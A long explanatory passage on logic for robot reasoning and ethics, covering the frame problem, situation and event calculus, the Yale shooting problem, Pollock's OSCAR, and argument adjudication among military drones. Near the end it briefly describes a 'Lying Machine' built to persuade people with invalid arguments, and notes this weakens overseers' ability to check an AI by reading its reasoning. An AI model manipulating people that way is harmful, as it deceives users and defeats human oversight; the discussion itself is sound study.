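The 2014 akrasia paper describes a compromise in which input goes first to a fast, shallow layer. If that layer classifies the situation as one that calls for moral reasoning, it passes the problem to a second layer, which looks for similar past cases. The robot uses DCEC only if the second layer can't produce a confident answer, so it usually avoids a full proof search. But if the shallow layer fails to detect a moral dilemma, the problem never reaches the logic that could have dealt with it.

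Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are cautiously optimistic because software verification routinely faces undecidability and still gets useful results. They suggest keeping a library of common proof patterns so that the prover doesn't have to derive them again each time. The comparison is fair up to a point. People who verify software can spend weeks on a proof before anyone runs the program, and they can rewrite the program if the proof fails. A robot beside a hospital bed may have only a few seconds, and it can't change the patient to make a proof work.

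Klassen and colleagues work on inference with limited effort. This would reduce computation and also help with the problem of logical omniscience, because an agent that stops reasoning after a fixed amount of work believes only what it has had time to work out. A robot could then allow for a tired nurse who hasn't put two facts together. It would also have to allow for its own unfinished reasoning, since it might stop just before concluding that its next action is forbidden.

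## Reasoning about actions and what they leave unchanged

McCarthy's plan for reaching the airport assumes that the car is still at home once the traveller has walked to it. This assumption is not explicit in the formulas because they don't include times, so at(car, home) is simply true. When a program reasons about a changing world, each fact needs a time or a situation attached to it, and the car's location before the walk no longer implies its location afterwards. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate formula for everything it doesn't affect.

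McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in 1969, using a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is a state of the world. The formula holds(f, s) means that fluent f holds in situation s, and result(a, s) is the situation that comes about when someone performs action a in s. Murray Shanahan gives a simple example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Object A is red and in the house, and two axioms describe what painting and moving do:

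```
holds(colour(x, c), result(paint(x, c), s))
holds(position(x, p), result(move(x, p), s))
```

Someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. It follows that A is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because nothing in the axioms rules out that moving a thing changes its colour. The missing conclusion needs a frame axiom:

```
holds(colour(x, c), s) → holds(colour(x, c), result(move(x, p), s))
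```

McCarthy and Hayes found the same gap when they tried to prove that someone who looks up a phone number and dials it will get into a conversation. Their axioms did not rule out the possibility that looking up the number would make the caller's telephone disappear, as Lenhart Schubert recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990).

### Counting the axioms

Suppose a hospital robot has 10 types of action and 30 fluents. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst-case number of frame axioms at 2 × actions × fluents, since each action-fluent pair needs one axiom for when the fluent holds beforehand and another for when it doesn't. That makes 600 for this robot, and an eleventh action could add 60 more. Most are statements like "opening the curtains does not empty the medicine cabinet".

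Raymond Reiter found a way to replace them with one successor-state axiom per fluent. For colour, the construction goes like this:

1. Collect all the ways in which an action can give a thing a colour. Here there is only painting.
2. Assume that the list is complete. If x was colour c before an action and isn't afterwards, the action must have painted x some other colour.
3. Combine the two into one formula:

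```
holds(colour(x, c), result(a, s))  ↔
     a = paint(x, c)
  ∨  (holds(colour(x, c), s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (a = paint(x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c))
```

A thing is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action wasn't painting it another colour. Painting A blue therefore makes it blue by the first half of the formula. If A is already blue, moving it to the garden leaves it blue by the second half, because moving isn't painting. The variable a ranges over every action, so there is no need for a separate formula for each one.

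The robot now needs 30 successor-state axioms, plus 10 for when each action is possible. This count leaves out some routine formulas that distinguish actions with different names. The 40 axioms also cover the effects of actions, which the 600 did not, so the saving is larger than the difference between 600 and 40.

Reiter called this a simple solution "(sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that actions have to come one at a time, take no time, and have definite outcomes, which excludes tossing a coin. The designer also has to work out indirect effects by hand, for example that moving a cup moves the spoon in it. Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor-state axioms solve only the representational part of the problem. The description is short, but a program that carries 30 fluents forward through 100 actions has to apply an axiom 3,000 times,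 mostly to conclude that nothing has changed.

The assumption in step 2 can also be false. If someone moves A into a pot of green paint, the axiom implies that A is still blue. If the robot then sees that A is green, it has a contradiction in memory. A designer can rewrite the axiom, but the robot can't fix it just by learning one more fact.

### Why "normally" needs a different kind of logic

Ordinary logic couldn't handle the taxi in McCarthy's airport example because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. This prevents it from expressing a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, such as McCarthy's example that turning the key starts the car. The rule fails if the battery is dead or the tank is empty, and nobody can list every exception. Leaving out the known exceptions makes the rule false, but including them means the robot has to prove that each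 is absent before it can expect the car to start. Thomason's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this "qualification problem" as a close relative of the frame problem.

Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, adds rules called defaults, each with a premise, a justification and a conclusion. If the reasoner accepts the premise, and the justification is consistent with everything else it accepts, it may draw the conclusion. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* gives an example in which Alice is in a room and Bob comes in. The default is that anyone who was in the room is still there, if that is consistent with everything else. Nothing contradicts Alice's still being there, so the reasoner concludes that she is. If it then learns that she slipped out as Bob came in, it withdraws that conclusion.

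This sounds circular, because what the reasoner may conclude depends on everything it concludes. Reiter solves this by starting with a candidate set of conclusions and using it for all the consistency checks. If the rules then generate exactly that set, it is an "extension" of the theory. A theory can have several extensions. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In one extension Nixon is a pacifist and in another he isn't. A cautious reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right.

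In McCarthy's circumscription, the formula ab(f, a, s) means that fluent f is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s. Under one axiom, a fluent persists unless it is abnormal. A model is a way of making all the axioms true, and it is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

### The Yale shooting problem

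*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) tests whether nonmonotonic logics give the conclusions their designers wanted. In its example, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person whom later papers call Fred.

```
1.  holds(alive, S0)
2.  holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3.  holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
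4.  holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))
```

There is no axiom about waiting, because waiting shouldn't do anything. Call the situation after loading S1, the one after waiting S2 and the one after shooting S3. The intended story comes from working forwards in time:

1. Nothing suggests that loading a gun kills people, so assume that it is normal in this respect. Fred is alive in S1, and by axiom 2 the gun is loaded.
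2. Assume that waiting is normal too. In S2 Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded.
3. By axiom 3 the shot is abnormal with respect to "alive", and Fred is dead in S3.

But we can also work backwards:

1. Assume that the shot is normal with respect to "alive".
2. By axiom 3, shooting a loaded gun is never normal in this respect. So the gun is not loaded in S2.
3. It was loaded in S1. So by axiom 4, waiting was abnormal with respect to "loaded".
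4. Assume that everything else is normal. Fred is alive throughout.

| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | the shot ends "alive" |
| Unwanted story | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | the wait ends "loaded" |

Both models have one abnormality, and no model can have fewer, because if nothing were abnormal, the gun would stay loaded during the wait and axiom 3 would then make the shot abnormal. Both models are therefore minimal, and all that follows about S3 is that Fred is alive or dead.

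A robot that is allowed to act whenever it finds no proof that an action will do harm could pull the trigger, because it cannot prove from these axioms that the shot will kill Fred.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result in default logic. Lifschitz objects that they rewrote McCarthy's abnormality axioms as defaults and never tested Reiter's own rule about persistence. This is true, but Thomason derives the anomaly from defaults that state persistence directly, so the choice of default isn't enough to avoid it. The result depends on how one writes the effect of shooting. The unwanted story uses axiom 3 backwards, to infer from Fred's survival that the gun was empty. In his own examples, Lifschitz writes effects as one-way rules of inference. Such a rule lets us infer from a loaded gun that the shot kills Fred, but not infer anything about the gun from Fred's survival. The default that the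 gun stays loaded then applies, and Fred dies.

### What the repairs settle

Yoav Shoham's repair prefers models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun's unloading comes before Fred's death, so this preference rules out the unwanted story. But it fails when we reason from a known outcome to its cause. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg 1989) gives a "murder mystery" as an example. Someone shoots at Fred with a gun that may or may not be loaded, then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. Anyone would conclude that the gun was loaded. Shoham's preference instead favours a story in which the gun was empty and Fred survived the shot, then died during the wait.

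Andrew Baker's repair, which Thomason describes, adds axioms guaranteeing a situation for every combination of fluents, including combinations that never occur in the story. In one of these situations Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting there is abnormal whatever happens in the story. Letting Fred survive therefore doesn't remove that abnormality, and having the gun become unloaded during the wait adds another.

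Other researchers minimise changes that have no cause. Shooting causes death, but nothing causes the gun to unload. Causal rules also help with indirect effects. Suppose the engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. If this rule is an ordinary implication, it can be used backwards. A program that turns the key may predict that the engine will stay off, since things tend to stay as they are, and conclude that the battery will be dead. Hudson Turner's causal logic blocks this conclusion because its rules only run from causes to effects. *Perceptual Reasoning* presents Pollock's solution, which he implemented in OSCAR and which relies on his account of how one argument defeats another.

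Reiter's successor-state axioms give the right answer without minimising anything. If a gun can stop being loaded only by being fired or unloaded, one that was loaded before the wait is still loaded after it. But the designer must know every way a gun can become unloaded.

Hanks and McDermott thought that patching circumscription missed the point. Circumscription had been appealing because one general definition of "as little abnormality as possible" was supposed to suit every problem. If researchers must work out which models are right and then adjust the logic to select them, "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion" and the logic is only a record of it. McDermott soon gave up on logicism.

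They were right about circumscription as a general theory of what "normally" means. Thomason lists fifteen stories that researchers have used to test their formalisms, among them the Stolen Car, the Stuffy Room and the Walking Turkey, and success on these doesn't guarantee success on a new one. But a criterion that someone has to choose for each kind of problem can be very useful. By 2001 Reiter's default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed. Its builders chose defaults over successor-state axioms because flipping a switch on the Shuttle had many indirect effects, and with defaults the program could derive these from a description of the hardware.

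### The event calculus

The situation calculus suits planning because it can be used to compare the results of different possible actions, but it is less suited to recording what has actually happened. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that the basic version cannot express that an action has occurred or will occur, or how long it takes. A robot with duties needs to know such things as what it promised yesterday and when a patient last received a dose of medicine.

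Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot's event calculus (1986), the core of DCEC, puts events on a single timeline instead. Versions differ, but a simple one has these axioms:

```
E1.  initially(f) ∧ ¬clipped(0, f, t)  →  holds(f, t)

E2.  happens(e, t1) ∧ initiates(e, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2
       ∧ ¬clipped(t1, f, t2)  →  holds(f, t2)

E3.  happens(e, t1) ∧ terminates(e, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2
       ∧ ¬restored(t1, f, t2)  →  ¬holds(f, t2)
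```

Here clipped(t1, f, t2) means that some event at or after t1 and before t2 terminates f, and restored(t1, f, t2) means that some event in that period initiates f. So a condition continues to hold, or not to hold, until an event changes it.

Suppose Fred is alive at time 0, and someone loads a gun at time 1, waits at 2 and shoots him at 3. Loading initiates "loaded", and shooting terminates "alive" if the gun is loaded. Assume also that no other events happen and that events have no other effects.

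1. Loading happens at 1 and initiates "loaded".
2. The only events from 1 onwards and before 3 are loading and waiting. Neither terminates "loaded", so it isn't clipped.
3. By E2 the gun is loaded at 3.
4. So the shot at 3 terminates "alive".
5. Nothing initiates "alive" between 3 and 4. By E3 Fred is not alive at 4.

Step 2 assumes that the lists of events and effects are complete. Circumscription can supply this assumption by minimising events and effects before working out what holds when. The gun then can't become unloaded during the wait, because that would require an event or effect that isn't on the lists. If we later learn that someone unloaded the gun at 2, we add that event to the list and no longer conclude that Fred is dead.

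Sally's belief that her marble is still in the basket has the same structure, except that the list contains only the events she knows about. A robot can make the same mistake. If a nurse gives a patient a painkiller while the robot is out of the room, the robot's list won't include that event. The robot will conclude that the patient hasn't had the drug and may give a second dose. The inference is correct given the list, so to prevent this, a designer has to make the robot check the patient's chart or ask the nurse before relying on the list.

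### Knowing what is relevant

Shanahan judges the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and this seems right for domains where someone can write down the relevant fluents and events. Philosophers have also used the term "frame problem" for a much broader question. In 1978 Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them "roughly faithful to the world" when it acts. Jerry Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

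A robot is taking a cup out of a cupboard to make tea. Its memory holds the cup's location, the room temperature, the date, the colour of the teapot and a vast number of other facts. It can't check them all every time it moves its arm. Most programs follow what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, changing only the entries that the action is known to affect. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location will now be wrong.

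Restricting the robot to relevant facts is difficult because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. A designer could write rules for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in, and it could do so only by noticing the relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress. Fodor argued that almost any fact can turn out to bear on what follows from an action, just as almost any fact can bear on a scientific theory, so no one can specify the relevant facts in advance.

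McDermott answered that people miss things too. A novice chess player fails to see consequences of a move even with every piece in plain view, and nobody thinks this makes human reasoning mysterious. Fodor replied that human limits may excuse a robot for stopping early, but its designer can't use them to work out where it should stop. I think Fodor is right, though the lack of a rule so far doesn't mean there can't be one.

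Fodor also attacked the idea that most things stay the same when someone acts. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. The logic can handle this, because a single short axiom describes the change. Thomason thinks that properties like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it, are harder. If "grue" is a fluent, there are unwanted extensions in which things stay grue by turning from green to blue. Designers avoid this by choosing sensible fluents, but then a person has already decided part of what is relevant before the logic is applied. This is the best reason for thinking that the wider problem remains.

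Thomason complains that philosophers stretched the frame problem until it was hard to distinguish from the general problem of formalising common sense. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, likewise describes the philosophers' objections as "merely superficially related" to one another. These complaints about the name are fair, but they matter less to someone who hopes to build an artificial person and would need to solve both problems.

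The wider problem also arises outside logic. Any system that stores more than it can consider at once has to select what to consider, and a designer who uses probabilities instead of formulas still has to choose the variables and decide which depend on which. Shanahan cites work arguing that neural networks face the problem too. Today's language models, which are programs running on ordinary computers, often pick out what matters in situations that no one listed for them. This counts against Fodor's view that relevance is a fundamental barrier to any computational account of how people form beliefs. It helps logicists less, because no one knows how to write a model's learned standard of relevance as axioms.

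## Conclusions that can be withdrawn: Pollock's OSCAR and later argument-based reasoners

John Pollock started from arguments, whereas default logic and circumscription start from a set of formulas and work out what follows if exceptions are as few as possible. His program OSCAR builds an argument for a conclusion, looks for arguments against it or against one of its steps, and then computes which conclusions survive. OSCAR may later withdraw a surviving conclusion because it perceives something new or has reasoned for longer.

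### From the armchair to a program

Pollock came to AI from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. His *How to Build a Person* (1989) introduced the OSCAR project, and *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) gave the theory of rationality behind it. He expected OSCAR's descendants to be persons, but the theory doesn't depend on that claim. According to Hitchcock's *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* (1999), Pollock thought AI had not kept its larger promises because researchers had relied on unstated intuitions about what is rational, when they needed a general theory that a computer could run.

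Pollock thought a theory of rationality was something like a grammar. People know how to reason, as they know how to speak, but they usually can't state the rules. A philosopher proposes some rules and looks for cases in which they give an irrational answer. Philosophers normally do this in their heads, but according to the OSCAR Project's website, this isn't good enough, because people can work through only small examples that way and often misjudge even those. Pollock therefore required a theory of rationality to run as a program on complex examples.

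Running a theory of reasoning as a program is a good test of it, because a program can't run if one of its steps is undefined, and it may draw conclusions its author never foresaw. Hitchcock says that running OSCAR exposed problems that careful human readers had missed, and that Pollock often changed his theory in response. But someone still has to judge whether the output is rational, so a theory can pass the test and be wrong.

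Hitchcock also worries that a theory describing how people reason would include whatever is irrational in human reasoning. Pollock partly answered this by also treating rationality as a design problem. Psychologists had told him that people have a built-in rule for inferring q from "if p then q" and p, but none for inferring not-p from "if p then q" and not-q. He saw nothing wrong with giving a machine both rules.

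### A red object under a red lamp

A defeasible reason supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Pollock's *OSCAR* uses colour vision to explain the two ways such a reason can fail. Suppose an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. If Claudio, who is usually right, says that it isn't red, his remark is a rebutting defeater, a reason for the opposite conclusion. If a red light is shining on the object, that is an undercutting defeater. It breaks the connection between looking red and being red, but it is no reason to think that the object isn't red, since the object could still be something red, such as a tomato.

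Suppose a robot's reasoning so far is:

```
1.  The object looks red.                           perceived
2.  The object is red.                              from 1
3.  There is a red lamp above the object.           perceived
4.  Looking red is no guide to being red here.      from 3
```

Line 4 undercuts the step from line 1 to line 2. Pollock's rules for what the robot should believe are roughly as follows. Whatever is given stands. An argument stands if all its steps do. A step stands unless an argument that stands supports a defeater for it. A conclusion that is not given stands if at least one argument for it does.

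1. Lines 1 and 3 are given, so they stand.
2. Nothing attacks the step from 3 to 4, so line 4 stands.
3. Line 4 undercuts the step from 1 to 2, so line 2 falls.

The robot now has no view about the object's colour. Then it notices that the lamp is unplugged, which undercuts the step from 3 to 4. Line 4 is defeated and nothing else attacks the step from 1 to 2, so the robot again believes that the object is red, without anyone having to rewrite an axiom.

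OSCAR also treats perception more sensibly than DCEC does. It takes a camera image as only a reason to believe something, whereas under DCEC's rules an agent knows whatever it perceives.

### When arguments attack each other

The rules don't settle every case. Suppose you are in a windowless room, and a reliable person comes in and says it is raining. Another, equally reliable, says it isn't. The two arguments rebut each other, so the rules allow either one to stand if the other falls. Pollock solves this by considering every assignment that obeys the rules and accepting only the arguments that stand in all of them, which here means you should believe neither person.

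He tested this on a harder case. A newspaper reports that a fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. Each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, which is a strong reason to think that it will lose. But if every ticket loses, no ticket wins, and the newspaper is wrong. It would be absurd to reject the report on these grounds, yet Pollock's 1986 theory gave the wrong answer. The 1995 theory avoids this as follows:

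1. If all the other tickets lose, then by the report ticket 1 wins. So the arguments about the other tickets together rebut the argument that ticket 1 loses. The same goes for every ticket.
2. Each permitted assignment therefore has 999,999 of these arguments standing and one falling. There are a million such assignments.
3. In none of them do all million arguments stand. So the argument that no ticket wins always falls, and the report always stands.
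4. Each argument that a particular ticket loses falls in one assignment. So we shouldn't conclude of any ticket that it will lose, only that it very probably will.

Some arguments defeat themselves. If a stranger says "Nothing I tell you is reliable", believing it removes the reason for believing it. The argument can't consistently be called defeated or undefeated, because each status implies the other. Pollock's 1995 theory assigns it neither, so we don't accept what the stranger said, but we can still accept that the stranger said it. Default logic has no extension in such a case, so it can't accept the harmless premise without the conclusion.

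### How strong is a reason?

Pollock measures the strength of a reason by comparison with statistics. If a type of evidence is right with probability r, it gives a reason of strength 2 × (r − 0.5), which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for evidence that is always right. Suppose things that look red are red 95% of the time, and Claudio is right 90% of the time. The strengths are then 0.9 and 0.8. In the 1995 theory, a weaker argument neither rebuts a stronger one nor weakens it, so Claudio's statement has no effect and the robot believes that the object is red with strength 0.9.

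Probability theory gives a different result. If the object was as likely to be red as not beforehand, and the two sources make independent errors, Claudio's remark lowers the probability that it is red from 95% to 68%. A robot about to do something irreversible should take that drop into account.

Pollock holds that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link. His argument, which Hitchcock endorses, concerns an engineer who calculates the size of a girder from 100 pieces of information, each with a probability of 0.99. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is 37%. If justified beliefs had to be probable, the engineer could never justify the result, and nobody could build bridges. But there is still a 63% chance that at least one piece of information is wrong, and engineers add safety margins because such errors happen. Hitchcock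 notes that Pollock doesn't answer the standard objection that people whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose. Pollock admitted that he was not confident OSCAR handled strengths correctly.

### Reasoning that never finishes

OSCAR's defeasible reasoning runs on top of a natural-deduction prover for first-order logic, which works both forwards from its premises and backwards from its goals. Given "P and Q", it immediately infers P and infers Q. It joins P and Q into "P and Q" only when "P and Q" is a goal, because if it joined them automatically, it would then join the results with each other and never stop.

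Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a standard library of test problems, chose 212 of them for a contest between OSCAR and Otter, a leading resolution prover. OSCAR was on average 40 times faster. It solved 16 problems that Otter couldn't, and Otter solved 3 that OSCAR couldn't. The result is impressive, but the contest tested deduction, not the defeasible reasoning that makes OSCAR unusual.

Pollock's website, *John L. Pollock*, describes OSCAR as the first defeasible reasoner able to work in a logic as rich as first-order logic. Because first-order logic is undecidable, no program can always tell whether a defeater exists. If OSCAR had to rule out every defeater before accepting a conclusion, it might never finish. It therefore accepts conclusions that its arguments so far do not defeat, and keeps looking for more arguments. Pollock calls this "doubly defeasible" because further reasoning can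 make OSCAR withdraw a conclusion even without new information.

Pollock's run of the Yale shooting problem shows this happening. He tells OSCAR that the victim is alive and the gun loaded at time 20, that someone fires the gun at time 30, and that firing a loaded gun at the victim causes death 10 units later. OSCAR has to work out whether the victim is alive at time 50.

1. Conditions tend to last, so the victim is alive at 50. OSCAR reports this as a justified belief.
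2. For the same reason, the gun is still loaded at 30.
3. So the shot kills the victim, who is not alive at 50. This conclusion and the one in step 1 rebut each other.
4. A further rule says that if an event is enough to end a condition, we shouldn't assume that the condition outlasts the event. This undercuts step 1.
5. Step 1 falls and step 3 stands. The victim is dead.

OSCAR received no new information about the gun or the victim between steps 1 and 5. A robot that had to act right after step 1 would have believed that the shot was harmless. More time makes such mistakes less likely, but the robot can never be sure that it has found every defeater.

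### Plans and likings

OSCAR plans by the same kind of reasoning. Most planning programs assume a complete description of the situation, but Pollock objected that nobody who adopts a kitten knows everything relevant about every kitten in the world. His planner works backwards from the goal. In one of his examples, OSCAR is in a library and its goal is to know the time. It could find out by reading the clock. To do that it must be at the clock, and it can get there from the library. OSCAR concludes that going to the clock and reading it will achieve the goal. This conclusion is defeasible, so if OSCAR learns that the clock has stopped, it can withdraw the plan and try to repair it.

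Pollock judged the planner "not particularly impressive", roughly equal to an earlier program called UCPOP, but it showed that the approach could work. He was still designing a planner that would weigh probabilities and values. For this he had a way of estimating missing probabilities, which Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, illustrates with a patient called Bernard. People with Bernard's symptoms have a certain disease with probability a = 0.6. If one test is positive the probability is r = 0.8, and if another is positive it is s = 0.75. Both are positive. These figures alone don't fix the probability that Bernard has the disease, but Pollock gives a default estimate:

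```
rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)  =  0.24 / 0.27  =  0.889
```

Like any other default, it gives way to better information, for example that the two tests tend to go wrong together.

An agent also needs some basis for choosing its goals. For Pollock, the purpose of rationality is to make the world more to the agent's liking, so the choice ultimately depends on how much the agent likes the situation it believes it is in. Hitchcock counts seven kinds of state in the model: beliefs, intentions, likings for whole situations, likings for particular features of situations (which save time), and desires for goals, for the means to them and for immediate action. The agent also has quick, inflexible routines, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a flame, but reasoning can override them.

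One advantage of this model is that it allows desires to be irrational. Addicts often know they would be better off without their desire for a drug. In a model with only beliefs and desires, it is hard to explain what is wrong with that desire. In Pollock's model, the desire is irrational because satisfying it leads to situations the addict likes less than the alternatives.

Hitchcock doubts Pollock's rule that an agent acts on its strongest immediate desire. A castaway, for example, may desperately want to drink the last of the water and only weakly want to save it. Pollock seems to assume that reasoning would rid a fully rational agent of the excess desire, while Hitchcock thinks the agent could also keep the desire and override it. Either way, an engineer should want the override, since it still works when reasoning fails to remove the desire.

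### An agent with only its own likings

In Pollock's model, reasoning can correct a liking for a whole situation only by correcting the beliefs behind it. This is why Hitchcock calls the model egoistic. "Morally speaking," Hitchcock writes, "Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster." Most parents like a situation better if their baby is healthy, so an agent built on this model might look after a baby very well. But if a parent doesn't care whether the baby is healthy, nothing in the model makes this indifference irrational.

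He calls the model solipsistic because it doesn't provide for discussion with other agents. OSCAR can use Claudio's remark as evidence about a colour, but when a nurse tells a robot to stop, the robot shouldn't just estimate how likely the nurse is to be right. The model is also unsocial because its agents can't belong to groups that make decisions together, such as the one that runs a hospital ward.

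A designer could give a robot a strong liking for situations in which patients are well. This might produce good behaviour, but the robot would weigh a patient's pain against everything else it liked, and it could not discover that its likings were bad. The alternative is to add duties that apply regardless of what the robot likes, as DCEC does with its rule that derives an intention from an obligation. OSCAR's account of belief could stay the same, because Hitchcock's three complaints are about its practical reasoning.

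### Drones over a hospital

A robot with the right duties still has to decide what to believe when its sources disagree. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) address this problem in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*. They admire OSCAR but object that it has no rules for individual inductive steps. This is hard to reconcile with OSCAR's code, where the rule about conditions lasting has explicit premises and a strength. They also object that OSCAR is limited to first-order logic and so can't represent beliefs without risking inconsistency. This objection is stronger because a program that weighs reports has to reason about what each source believes.

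In their example, a NATO squad hears that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. Civilians may also be inside. An "adjudicator" program has to decide whether the squad may destroy the building under the doctrine of double effect, a principle about actions with both good and bad effects. The decision depends on one of the doctrine's conditions, here called G, which requires the good effects to outweigh the bad by a set margin.

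1. A high-altitude drone detects nobody and concludes that the building is empty. Destroying it would then prevent no attack, so the drone believes not-G.
2. A low-altitude drone has a software fault and reports that someone is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator treats it as having no opinion on G.
3. Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. The radar unit believes G.
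4. The squad repairs the low-altitude drone, which looks through a window and finds that the people are civilians and the "weapon" is a car engine. It now believes not-G.

The adjudicator's belief in a claim is at level 1 if some other agent believes the claim. It reaches level 2 if, in addition, more agents believe the claim than withhold judgement, and level 3 if more also believe it than believe the opposite. Level 4 requires every agent to believe it. For not-G, this gives:

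| After report | Believe not-G | Withhold | Believe G | Published level | Level by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The published level after report 2 doesn't fit the definitions. One believer isn't more than one withholder, and if a tie were enough, the level would be 3. A worse problem is that the formal definition of "more" requires only that if any agents take one side, some agent takes the other, so a single believer can match any number of opponents. After report 3, G and not-G would both reach level 3.

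The adjudicator ends with a level 3 belief that the condition fails, so it doesn't approve the strike. The verdict is right, but the reasoning is poor. The high-altitude drone believes not-G because it thinks the building is empty, and by the end two other devices have found people inside. Without the drone's vote, the count is one against one. In Pollock's scheme, these sightings would rebut the claim that the building is empty, provided they were at least as strong as the evidence for it, and the drone's belief in not-G would lose its support.

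Bringsjord and colleagues say that their method weighs arguments and doesn't merely add up opinions, although the levels they define do count opinions. They rely on this distinction to answer theorems by the economist Kenneth Arrow and his successors, which show that no method of combining preferences or judgements can meet several reasonable-looking conditions at once.

ShadowProver, the group's theorem prover, took between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds to run the adjudicator's reasoning about each report. The group calls this a partial implementation. It had not yet built the ethical reasoning for this scenario into a robot's operating system, where the group thinks such reasoning belongs.

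### Fog, dust and Monty Hall

The group's 2024 paper, *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, uses a scale of eleven likelihoods, with "certain" at the top and "counterbalanced" in the middle. A belief based on perception is "evident", one level below certain, because perception can mislead. The 2021 paper already contained Pollock's weakest-link principle, as a rule that gives a conclusion the likelihood of its least likely premise.

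The program ShadowAdjudicator applies the scale to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different, empty door and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching loses only if the first choice was right, so it wins two times in three. The program proves this case by case, and the conclusion rates as evident. The popular argument for staying is that two doors are left, so the odds must be even. The only support for that step is that many people believe it, and such testimony makes it at most "more likely than not". The argument for switching therefore ranks higher, and the program accepts it. But if a designer mistakenly entered the step as a rule of probability instead of as testimony, the bad argument might rank just as high.

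The group also tested a physical robot, PERI.2, on a puzzle in which it reads clues and places coloured shapes on a board. One clue left four possible positions for a blue square. The robot used other clues to rule out three of them, proved that the square belonged in the fourth and put it there. When the researchers hid some of the clues with a fog machine, the robot couldn't find a proof and so couldn't solve the puzzle. If a robot might do harm, it is better for it to fail this way than to act without a proof.

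A simulation on a simple grid uses the drones again. This time, when the high-altitude drone sees only a wall, the adjudicator doesn't conclude that the building is empty, and the likelihood of a threat is counterbalanced. It remains counterbalanced when a dust storm blocks the low-altitude drone's view. The radar unit then detects two men around a device, and a threat becomes more likely than not. Finally the dust clears, the low-altitude drone sees a car engine, and a threat becomes unlikely.

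This is better than counting votes, because a source that saw nothing no longer counts as a witness. But the last step relies on a rule, written for this scenario, that the drone's camera outranks the radar. With the opposite rule, the adjudicator would have kept believing that there was probably a threat. Pollock wanted a reason's strength to reflect its reliability, which an agent could learn from experience. In the simulation, the designers supplied the ranking, so the proof shows only that the verdict follows from it.

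The 2024 paper also describes the Lying Machine, a program Clark built in 2010 to persuade people with any argument that would work, valid or not. It models its audience's beliefs and likely reasoning mistakes. In experiments, people found its arguments credible even when they also saw valid rebuttals. This casts doubt on the idea that human overseers can keep a robot honest by reading its reasoning. The overseers also need a separate program that checks every step.

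## Obligation in logic and its paradoxes

A robot has to work out what it ought to do as well as what to believe. DCEC has a rule that turns a duty into an intention, but the rule takes the duty as given. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, covers which duties follow from others and which can hold at the same time. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951.

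### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system adds one operator to propositional logic. O(P) means "it ought to be that P". P is forbidden if O(¬P), and permitted if it isn't forbidden. Bringsjord and colleagues set out three axioms and two rules:

```
A1.  every formula that is true by its form alone, such as P ∨ ¬P
A2.  O(P → Q) → (O(P) → O(Q))
A3.  O(P) → ¬O(¬P)
R1.  from P and P → Q, infer Q
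R2.  if P is a theorem, infer O(P)
```

Under A2, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if it ought to be that a nurse who gives a drug also records it, and the nurse ought to give the drug, then the nurse ought to record it. A3 means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. R1 is the ordinary rule for "if ... then".

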